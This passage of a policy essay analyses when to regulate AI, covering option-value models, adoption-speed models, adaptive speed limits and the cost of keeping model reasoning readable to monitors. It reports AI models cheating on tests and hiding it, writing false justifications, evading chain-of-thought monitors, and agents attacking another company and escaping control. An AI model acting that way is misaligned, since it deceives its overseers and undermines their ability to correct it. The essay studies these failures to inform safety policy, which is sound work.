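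Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and will earn 100 this year. From next year it will earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now brings an expected profit of 100. An investor who waits a year builds only if earnings are high, for a profit of 650. A 50% chance of 650 next year is worth about 295 today, so waiting is better by 195, even though building now would be profitable on average.

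Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced both theories to two periods and showed that they give the same formula for option value. Waiting is valuable only if the investor learns something in the meantime and is still free to use it.

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours restraint and Dixit and Pindyck's favours holding back on spending, so the two can conflict over a safety rule. The OECD points out that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects may be irreversible, and gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot readily convert to another use. A developer likewise cannot recover what it spent on meeting a duty that the legislature later repeals, and the legislature may never repeal it. These are reasons to wait. The case for restraining the technology early is that nobody can recall an open-weight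 model after people have downloaded it, and customers may be unable to give up a technology they have built their work around.

### A two-period example

Suppose a rule costs 1 in each period, and there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the rule prevents a loss of 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

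A legislature that acts now gives up 1 in the first period and prevents an expected loss of 0.2, so it is 0.8 worse off in that period. If the technology proves dangerous, it keeps the rule and gains 9 in the second period. Otherwise it repeals the rule. A 20% chance of gaining 9 is worth 1.8, so acting now is worth 1.0 overall after subtracting the first-period loss of 0.8.

A legislature that waits loses nothing in the first period and adopts the rule only if the technology proves dangerous. Waiting would also be worth 1.8 if the legislature could be sure of adopting the rule in time. But by then opponents may have grown stronger, or the technology may have spread beyond the law's reach. If r is the chance that the legislature can still adopt an effective rule, waiting is worth 1.8 × r. Acting now is better if r is below 1.0/1.8, or about 56%.

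If the legislature can never repeal the rule, it also loses 1 in the second period when the technology is safe, which is 80% likely. That reduces the value of acting now from 1.0 to 0.2 and lowers the threshold for r to about 11%.

The 0.8 lost here is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's formula. A legislature that hadn't learned the truth would still want the rule in the second period, because it prevents an expected loss of 2 at a cost of 1, for a gain of 1. Learning the truth raises that gain to 1.8. A legislature that acts early but can repeal the rule keeps all the option value.

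Let c be the cost per period, p the probability of danger, and a and b the losses that the rule prevents in the two periods. With repeal possible, acting now is better if r is below

1 − (c − p × a) / (p × (b − c))

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if later adoption is certain | Acting now is better if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Repeal impossible | 0.2 | 1.8 | 11% |
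| Cost of 0.5 per period | 1.6 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Cost of 2 per period | −0.2 | 1.6 | Never |
| 10% chance of danger | 0 | 0.9 | Never |
| 40% chance of danger | 3.0 | 3.6 | 83% |
| Second-period loss of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | Never |
| Second-period loss of 20 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 79% |
| First-period loss of 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 67% |

The result depends heavily on the cost of the rule, the probability of danger, the size of the later loss and the possibility of repeal. Doubling the cost, halving the probability or halving the later loss would each remove the case for acting now. The first-period loss matters less. Even if it were zero, acting now would be better if r were below 44%, because the early rule mainly protects against being unable to act later.

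The cost of the rule matters more here than in the break-even test for a catastrophe, where the hazard rate was far more uncertain than the cost. The first-period cost is certain, but most of the benefit comes later and only if the technology is dangerous. So a cheap rule can be worth adopting on weak evidence even when an expensive one against the same danger is not.

Nobody can measure r. A delayed rule may also be weaker. For example, SB 53 replaced the vetoed SB 1047 but left out the outside audits in the earlier bill. If a later rule were certain to pass but prevented only half of the second-period loss, waiting would be worth 0.8, less than the 1.0 from acting now.

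### Gradual adoption while time reveals the danger

The example assumes that the truth emerges after one period whatever the legislature does. The best-known economic model of how fast AI should spread, from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), relies on a similar assumption. It divides the economy into many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation that harms democracy or AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. The damage in each sector using the new technology is proportional to the technology's capability, and some of these sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

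Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once a year's gain from the new technology exceeds

(chance that the disaster strikes that year) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (loss if it cannot)

The loss is the present value of all future damage and lost output. Sectors with small potential damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

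In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming and, if it does, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

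In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed the output. One reason is that faster improvement also makes the eventual damage grow faster. Another is that it puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of that value. By the model's formula, after 40 years without a disaster, 78% of sectors should have switched in the case with slower growth and only 30% in the case with faster growth. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

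The delays are this long because learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If a coming disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the formula would give full adoption in less than 12 years for the technology that improves by 2.6%. The illustration shows how the right delay depends on the speed of learning, but this sensitivity makes it a poor guide to how many years governments should hold AI back.

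Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with high-risk sectors going before low-risk ones. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. A single tax on using the technology can slow all sectors down but cannot correct the order. A government can do better than no regulation by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and keeping high-risk sectors out until people know more, if it can tell which sectors are which.

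Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and list several ways its conclusions could change. For instance, if regulation can prevent misuse directly, faster adoption may be best. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

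### Learning from adoption itself

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm by using AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that they find out in the first period rises in proportion to adoption in that period, from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and a loss of 4 per period if AI is harmful. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people learn from use and can stop using AI later, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, because one bad period may reveal that many good ones are possible. (Gans's draft has a sign error in its formula for this limit. The 40% follows from its payoff equation, ignoring discounting.)

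Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives without adoption. The table shows results from his model using the same numbers and an assumed 50% chance that a laboratory detects harm if there is any.

| How people learn about harm | Can they reverse adoption? | Best first-period adoption, 20% chance of harm | Best first-period adoption, 28% chance of harm |
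|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 67% | 43% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

The two models differ most clearly for a government that would reject AI on present evidence, as in the column for a 28% chance of harm. If the evidence will come from the laboratory, the government should wait for it. If the evidence can come only from use, a government that waits learns nothing, so it should allow some adoption even if that adoption is irreversible. A more optimistic government should slow irreversible adoption in both models, but by less when it learns from use.

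The harms that Gans discusses include lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Some of these depend on how millions of people react, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In schools, for example, AI may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but over time it may also personalise their teaching. A short trial could detect the first effect and miss the second. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools to make the opposite point, suggesting that schools may be unable to give up AI even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

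Gans's argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, because people may have to suffer it to learn about it from use. He mostly leaves catastrophic risks aside. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, also limits his case against slowing down, since learning from use helps only if people can later withdraw the AI or repair the damage.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to fit into either model. OpenAI learned about the danger by testing its agents before any release, which resembles laboratory learning, but the test itself harmed another company. For some AI risks, developers need safeguards even for laboratory tests.

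A rule can also slow learning. If the rule in the two-period example stopped people from using the technology, and nobody could discover the truth without using it, acting now would be worth only 0.2. Without new evidence, the legislature would never see a reason to repeal the rule, so acting now would be worth the same as if repeal were impossible.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator about the danger. It accepts more risk than society would, because others bear part of the harm or it takes a large share of the gains. The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned or how strongly the firm's interests differ from society's.

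Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given the evidence it has, and caps the firm at that level. The firm can choose any level up to the cap and pays no tax. The regulator can raise the cap sooner if new evidence is reassuring, or leave it unchanged if the evidence is worrying.

They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself. If the firm knows more, it may prefer to stay below the cap, which also benefits society because the firm accepts more risk than society does. So whatever the firm knows, society expects to do at least as well under the cap as on the regulator's own path.

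Another policy might do better on average, but regulators would need to know more about the firm to design it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. The second property matters because companies have less reason to comply with a limit they expect the government to abandon.

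The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that exceed the cap. It also assumes that the regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

### The case for waiting

Legislators who act early have to write rules before they know what form the danger will take. For example, a duty that took effect only at release would have cost developers money without preventing the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

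Early rules can also keep poor methods in use. If a law requires a particular safety test, developers must keep running it even after researchers have found a better one. The old test may give false reassurance if models have learned to recognise it. Staff who run and document the test also have less time for work that might reveal a new danger.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a broader argument against early state rules. AI has uses in almost every industry, so a rule aimed at one harm can restrict many beneficial uses. Governments often lack technical staff, and AI may change faster than they can revise their rules. The largest loss may be the products that companies never develop because of a rule. Customers don't miss a medicine or a teaching tool that never existed, so they are unlikely to demand repeal of the rule that prevented it.

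The Cato Institute mentions forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years, though it calls them "incredibly bullish". At 2%, a rule that delayed the whole gain by a year would cost 2% of a year's world output. Most safety requirements would delay far less than that, but the potential gains are large enough that even a short, broad delay would be expensive.

Rules also tend to persist. Companies that have already paid to comply may see little benefit in a repeal that helps new competitors, and auditors would lose income. The Cato Institute says governments have tended to add regulations over the long run. It also worries about what it calls the "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products for California's rules because the state's market is so large. New York has already adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, so both legislatures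 would now have to act to correct a mistake in it.

The two-period example shows how much the value of acting early depends on being able to correct the rule later. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that an early rule addresses the right danger. If the legislature can replace a wrong rule with the right one after the first period, acting now is still worth 0.9, and the threshold for r is 50%. If it can repeal a wrong rule but not replace it, acting now is worth nothing.

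Those who favour waiting argue that governments can meanwhile study the technology and check which harms existing law already covers. By May 2024, 28 American states had passed laws to study AI in some way. The Cato Institute also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which give companies temporary relief from some rules while officials observe the results. Utah offers AI developers such relief. Colorado instead passed a law imposing duties on developers and users of AI in advance, and its governor worried that the law would deter innovation.

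The 2023 call for a pause is often cited as a warning against acting too early. In an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, prominent public figures asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that the laboratories and outside experts could develop shared safety protocols. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, with hindsight, the call "seems premature". More powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and developing them had taught people much about their benefits and dangers.

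### Replies and rules that produce evidence

A precaution can be justified even if the danger never appears. When the chance of danger is 20%, a sensible precaution will be unnecessary four times out of five. The lack of significant harm by June 2026 is some evidence that the risk in 2023 was low, but it does not settle whether a pause was reasonable given what people knew then. The Hugging Face attack, which came a month after Koh and Sanguanmoo published this judgement, weakens their claim a little, but it doesn't show that a six-month pause in 2023 would have prevented the attack.

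Some early rules are repealed quickly. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that included reporting requirements for companies whose models used more than a set amount of computing power. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within days of taking office. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, so the form of a rule affects the case for adopting it early. In the two-period example, if the legislature has a 50% chance of repealing an unnecessary rule, the threshold is 33%, compared with 11% for a permanent rule and 56% for one that the legislature can always repeal.

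The worry about poor methods is stronger for some rules than for others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that requires a laboratory to divide its computing power in constant shares between safety research, capability research and customers. The regulator sets these shares before it knows how productive safety research will be. In the cases that Gan tests, they do only slightly worse than constant shares chosen with that knowledge, unless safety research also makes models more capable. The result comes from simulations of one kind of rule, but it suggests that a duty to put resources into safety may stay useful for longer than a duty to run a named test.

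Waiting can also close off choices, even when no rule does. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, the dominant type of AI may be so far ahead that switching to a safer design is impractical. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs influenced which reactor designs were chosen early on, and later development stayed with those designs. He recommends public funding for designs that companies neglect, which would keep switching possible without restricting anyone's current use of AI.

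The most direct reply to the case for waiting is that some requirements, such as SB 53's reporting duties, restrict very little and mainly produce evidence. If the truth in the two-period example emerged only under the rule, acting now would be worth 1.0 and waiting 1.0 × r, so waiting would never be better, even if the legislature were certain it could adopt the rule later.

Reporting duties would also let society learn more from the same amount of use. In Gans's model, the argument for learning from use assumes that the government sees any harm that use reveals. But the developer may see the harm first and keep it private, as OpenAI reportedly did with most of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

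Whether such a duty is worth its cost depends on how much the legislature learns from it and whether legislators can act on the result. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, similarly concludes that for a company deciding whether to adopt AI, a pilot project is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is writing about business investment, but the same test applies to a light reporting rule.

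Suppose the truth in the two-period example has only a 50% chance of emerging after the first period, with or without the full rule. A reporting duty costs 0.1 and raises that chance to 90%, but prevents no harm itself. Imposing the full rule now is worth 0.6, waiting without reports is worth 1.4 × r, and requiring reports before deciding on the full rule is worth 1.72 × r − 0.1. If r is below about 41%, the legislature should impose the full rule now. If r is higher, it should require reports first. Waiting without reports is never the best choice with these numbers. But if reports raised the chance by only ten percentage points, they would not be worth their cost, and waiting without them would be best whenever r was above about 43%.

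## A small cost under growing pressure: keeping AI reasoning readable

Frontier models usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. A model fixing a software bug might list possible causes, test one, find that it was wrong and move on to the next, mostly in ordinary English. A person can read these notes, or a second AI model can monitor them and raise an alarm before the first model does any damage. Keeping the notes readable may require developers to give up little today and much more in a few years.

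The notes are informative because the model needs them. In the standard design, a language model performs a limited number of calculation steps for each token it writes. A long argument takes more steps, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. A break-in with many stages will probably leave traces in the text, but a model can tell a simple lie without writing any notes.

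In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, so a model that passed the tests must have cheated. One model wrote that tampering with the time function was "arguably cheating". Another cheated without mentioning it and told the user that it had made the fix. Across all the experiments, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

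Investigators also rely on the notes after an incident. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studied the Hugging Face attack alongside METR, had access to the agents' reasoning. Its chief scientist said that a lack of such transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

### Why developers might give up readable reasoning

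Writing is an inefficient way for a model to store its intermediate results. Each step inside the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, and choosing a single token discards most of that information. A design researchers call neuralese would feed the whole list back into the model for the next step. The model would keep more information and might need less computing power, but people cannot read the numbers. A milder change repeats part of the calculation several times before each token, so more of the reasoning is left out of the text.

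*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such designs limit what people can see even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. It suggests studying hybrids that do some reasoning internally and the rest in writing.

Reasoning can also become less readable even if the model's design stays the same. Developers may penalise long notes to save money, which teaches a model to abbreviate. Larger models can do more of the work without writing it down. Training can produce strange language, such as "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* quotes.

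If unreadable models turn out to be cheaper, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable while its rivals switch will be like the careful firm in the two-firm race, paying for a precaution that mostly benefits other people.

### What the monitorability tax measures

The monitorability tax is the safety tax on keeping AI reasoning readable, and it can take different forms. If a safer system needs 30% more computing to reach the same test score, the tax is 30% in computing power. If the developer won't use the extra computing, the tax is a lower score instead. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests another unit, the slowdown in a developer's progress. For example, a safety measure might set the developer back as much as slowing all its staff and computers by 20%.

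Guan and colleagues measured one form of the monitorability tax, the cost of running a smaller model for longer, in a study described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments and scored each model by multiplying two rates: how often a monitor detected the target behaviour when it was present, and how often it correctly reported its absence. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

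OpenAI then trained a family of models of different sizes. The largest used about a hundred times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. All the models received the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which determines how much a model writes before it answers. To compare capability, OpenAI averaged the models' pass rates on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming contests.

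A small model that wrote a lot could match the capability of a large model that wrote little, and its behaviour was easier for monitors to predict, probably because a large model does more calculation per token and can leave more of its reasoning unwritten. But the small model used more computing power in total. If it costs a tenth as much per token but writes twenty times as many tokens, running it costs twice as much for the same capability, a tax of 100%.

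The developer could instead use the extra computing to let the large model write more. OpenAI found that the large model was then slightly more capable than the small one, but harder to monitor. So for a developer that would have used the extra computing anyway, the tax is a small loss of capability.

These results come from one family of models. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the pattern. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ for other work. The study also did not account for waiting time, which matters to customers who want an answer in seconds.

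Nobody outside the companies has measured the other form of the tax, the efficiency that developers give up by rejecting unreadable designs. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* argues that nobody can know its size until an unreadable model outperforms the best readable ones. Its author and his colleagues asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AGI arrives, though the answers varied enormously. The author thinks unreadable designs will probably win if they are more than about three times as efficient.

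Research may also reduce the sacrifice needed to keep AI reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its output. The training does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn to please one. Monitorability improved in all three cases where the starting model's reasoning had become less useful. If the method also works on the largest models, developers could recover some readability without switching to smaller ones.

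### Who has to agree, for three sizes of tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) compares the tax on developers with the benefit to society and describes three ways to coordinate: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The larger the tax, the stronger the arrangement has to be. If the tax is smaller than the developer's own benefit from readable reasoning, no agreement is needed, because the developer has no reason to switch away from it.

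An example with invented numbers can show where the boundaries might lie. Suppose a developer could run an unreadable model for $1 billion a year. Readable reasoning is worth $30 million a year to the developer because it helps staff find faults before customers do, and another $400 million to everyone else because it lowers risk. If the developer broke a public promise to keep its reasoning readable, it would lose $100 million in contracts and reputation.

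| Monitorability tax | Extra cost per year | Net gain to the developer from switching | What could keep its reasoning readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | −$10 million | Its own interest |
| 10% | $100 million | $70 million | An agreement between companies |
| 40% | $400 million | $370 million | A law, or an international agreement |

With a 10% tax, the developer keeps its promise because it would lose $100 million by breaking it and gain only $70 million. But if outsiders would discover a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls to $50 million, which is less than the gain, so the developer would profit on average from breaking its promise. Such an agreement therefore needs inspections or reliable disclosure.

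With a 40% tax, a promise is not enough, and a law would have to add an expected penalty of more than $270 million, far above the maximum per violation in SB 53. A government could also refuse to buy models whose reasoning falls below a readability standard. The requirement would still be narrowly worthwhile, since its total benefit of $430 million exceeds its cost by $30 million.

Foreign competition could eliminate that margin. If half the developer's customers moved to a foreign rival with an unreadable model, the benefit would fall to $215 million and the tax to $200 million. The remaining $15 million would have to cover all the developer's lost profit. Delaney and colleagues propose an international agreement for situations like this. In the post, the co-author calls such an agreement difficult but possible if the United States and China both conclude that readable reasoning is in their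 interest.

Tripling the cost would add $2 billion a year, more than four times the total benefit in the example. No agreement could make that expense worthwhile for all the developer's work unless the danger were much greater than assumed here.

### Agreeing before the cheaper design works

Developers may find it easier to agree while nobody knows whether unreadable designs will succeed. None has built its products around them yet, and each can still imagine falling behind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a design will work and create the 40% tax in the table. The expected gain from being free to switch is then 20% of $370 million, or $74 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of breaking the promise. Once a developer has proved that the design works, the gain is the full $370 million, and the promise will probably fail unless a law has replaced it.

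The benefit of an early agreement is also less certain. There is an 80% chance that the design would have failed anyway, and the agreement would then prevent nothing. The expected net benefit to society is therefore a fifth of $30 million, or $6 million a year. Inspections that cost $10 million a year would make the agreement a net loss. If the tax were 10% instead, the expected net benefit would be $66 million a year, which easily covers the inspections.

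An agreement that covers research as well as products could delay the discovery of an unreadable design that would make the agreement hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that a company can stop work on such a design more cheaply early in its development. A developer that stops early can also still adopt the design later if researchers learn to read a model's internal calculations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a weak version of this policy, in which developers should, "all else equal", prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods give similar insight. That condition will not hold if the unreadable design is much cheaper.

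The co-author's post also raises a more serious doubt about the framework. If companies kept an agreement for a few years and it then collapsed, they might all apply enormous computing power to the newly permitted designs. Capabilities could then jump, which may be more dangerous than gradual change. But the agreement would have given researchers several more years with AI systems they could partly understand and use for safety research. The co-author was undecided, but guessed that readable reasoning was still worth trying to preserve, though he thought the case was less clear than when the project began.

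### Whether readable reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

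These percentages may make the notes look worse than they are. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

Guan and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning need not be completely faithful for monitoring to work, as long as a monitor can predict the behaviour that matters. Their results support this on average, but a convincing explanation can mislead a monitor. In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or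 explain the result, and models from the same family may share blind spots. Still, a regulator could not assume that adding the chain of thought always improves monitoring. If a law accepted readable reasoning as proof of safety, the public could be less protected than people believed.

Legislators could also lock a weak method into law. Redwood Research observes that legislators have to choose a safety measure in advance, partly based on what outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a mandate might prevent models from being rewarded for each good step of reasoning, which some researchers want to do. This may make models safer, but it means training the written reasoning directly. If a model learns to write whatever looks good, its written reasoning may stop reflecting what it does.

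Requiring a readability score could create the same problem. A developer that trained its model to score well might get tidier notes without changing the model's behaviour. The Forum therefore advises against training the notes to "look nice" and does not recommend publishing them, since public criticism might tempt developers to clean them up.

In a related experiment, Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics, including cheating. Monitorability fell noticeably in only one of their 13 evaluations, so a single test required by law could easily have missed the change.

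### GPT-6 Astra and the proposals for disclosure

In the two large training runs it examined, the 2025 study found little sign that further training was making models harder to monitor. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

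OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Astra also received fewer warnings for serious misconduct in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Warnings can become rarer because a model behaves better or because monitors detect less of its misconduct, so lower monitorability makes this evidence harder to interpret.

The cause of the decline is disputed. Gizmodo describes a news report that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that repeats internal calculations. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's design had not caused the decline. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*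 says that OpenAI recently changed its models' design to let them compute for longer before each token. If so, OpenAI may already know part of the efficiency gain that outsiders can only guess at.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text needed less written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI called these two measures imperfect proxies, but concluded that its models will become harder to monitor as it scales them up. Inc. Russia reports that the desire to save computing power also contributed, and that models with more control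 over their written reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, said that it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits and avoid "races to the bottom", according to The Stack. Such an agreement between companies would also bind OpenAI.

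Such an agreement would need figures that companies could compare. Redwood Research proposes that developers report opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of calculation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The reports would cover products and unreleased prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside experts would review tests of monitorability about twice a year, and each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against readability.

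Some of this information is already public. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for developers to report four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much the reasoning helps the monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company reported all four, but each indicator was reported by at least one. Disclosure therefore looks feasible, and its direct burden should be small compared with that of giving up a more efficient design.

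Redwood Research suggests that reviewers could check a company's claims by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. This would work only if employees felt free to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about readability. According to Understanding AI, two of them said OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

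*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. Applying that principle to every use of AI would be extremely expensive if unreadable designs proved ten times as efficient as readable ones.

### Paying the tax only where the risk is high

A developer does not have to use the same system for every task. If a share f of its work requires a readable system that costs m times as much, the total cost rises by

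f × (m − 1)

Suppose readable reasoning costs ten times as much as ordinary reasoning, and 1% of the work is risky enough to need it. Out of 100 units of work, the 99 ordinary units cost 99 and the risky one costs 10. The total is 109 instead of 100, so requiring readable reasoning for the risky work adds 9% to the total cost.

| Cost of the readable system | Used for 0.1% of work | Used for 1% of work | Used for 10% of work |
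|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 times as much | 9.9% | 99% | 990% |

For the developer with running costs of $1 billion a year, a requirement that made all of its work ten times as expensive would add $9 billion a year. Applying the requirement to only 1% of the work would add $90 million, which is low enough for an agreement between companies to hold in the earlier example. If most of the catastrophic risk lies in that 1%, the public still gets most of the benefit.

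The risky tasks' share has to be measured in computing power, and these tasks may be unusually long. If 1% of tasks are risky and each uses twenty times as much computing as an ordinary task, they account for about 17% of all computing. Making those tasks use ten times as much computing then raises the total by about 151%. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining a separate readable model, which the developer must pay even if it rarely uses the model.

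Some critical tasks are easy to identify, such as training a new frontier model or moving a large company's main database. Companies can also give dangerous permissions to only a few agents, just as they let only a few employees make payments from their bank accounts. Customers might choose the expensive system voluntarily, but mainly for tasks where they would bear the loss from a mistake themselves.

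Sorting errors can quickly use up the savings. Suppose 1% of equally long tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The developer then uses the expensive system for 5.75% of its work, and the tax rises from 9% to about 52%. A fifth of the dangerous tasks still run on the unreadable model.

Whether a filter would have flagged the agents in the Hugging Face attack depends on its criterion. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a filter based on the task's subject would probably have flagged them. A filter based on access to outside systems might have missed them, because they were supposed to be working in a closed environment.

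OpenAI monitors all customer work in which Astra uses tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". Tool use is easy to detect, but nearly everything a coding agent does involves tools. A narrower criterion for monitoring would use less compute, but OpenAI would have to recognise a dangerous task before the agent began it.

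## What slowing frontier development would cost and buy

Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. It requires a far greater sacrifice than keeping AI reasoning readable, because every customer would wait months or years for better models and a country could lose its lead over foreign rivals. Its supporters also expect a far greater benefit, since they think the extra time could prevent an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

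### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought delaying critical capabilities by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models pursue the goals people intend. In his view, the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

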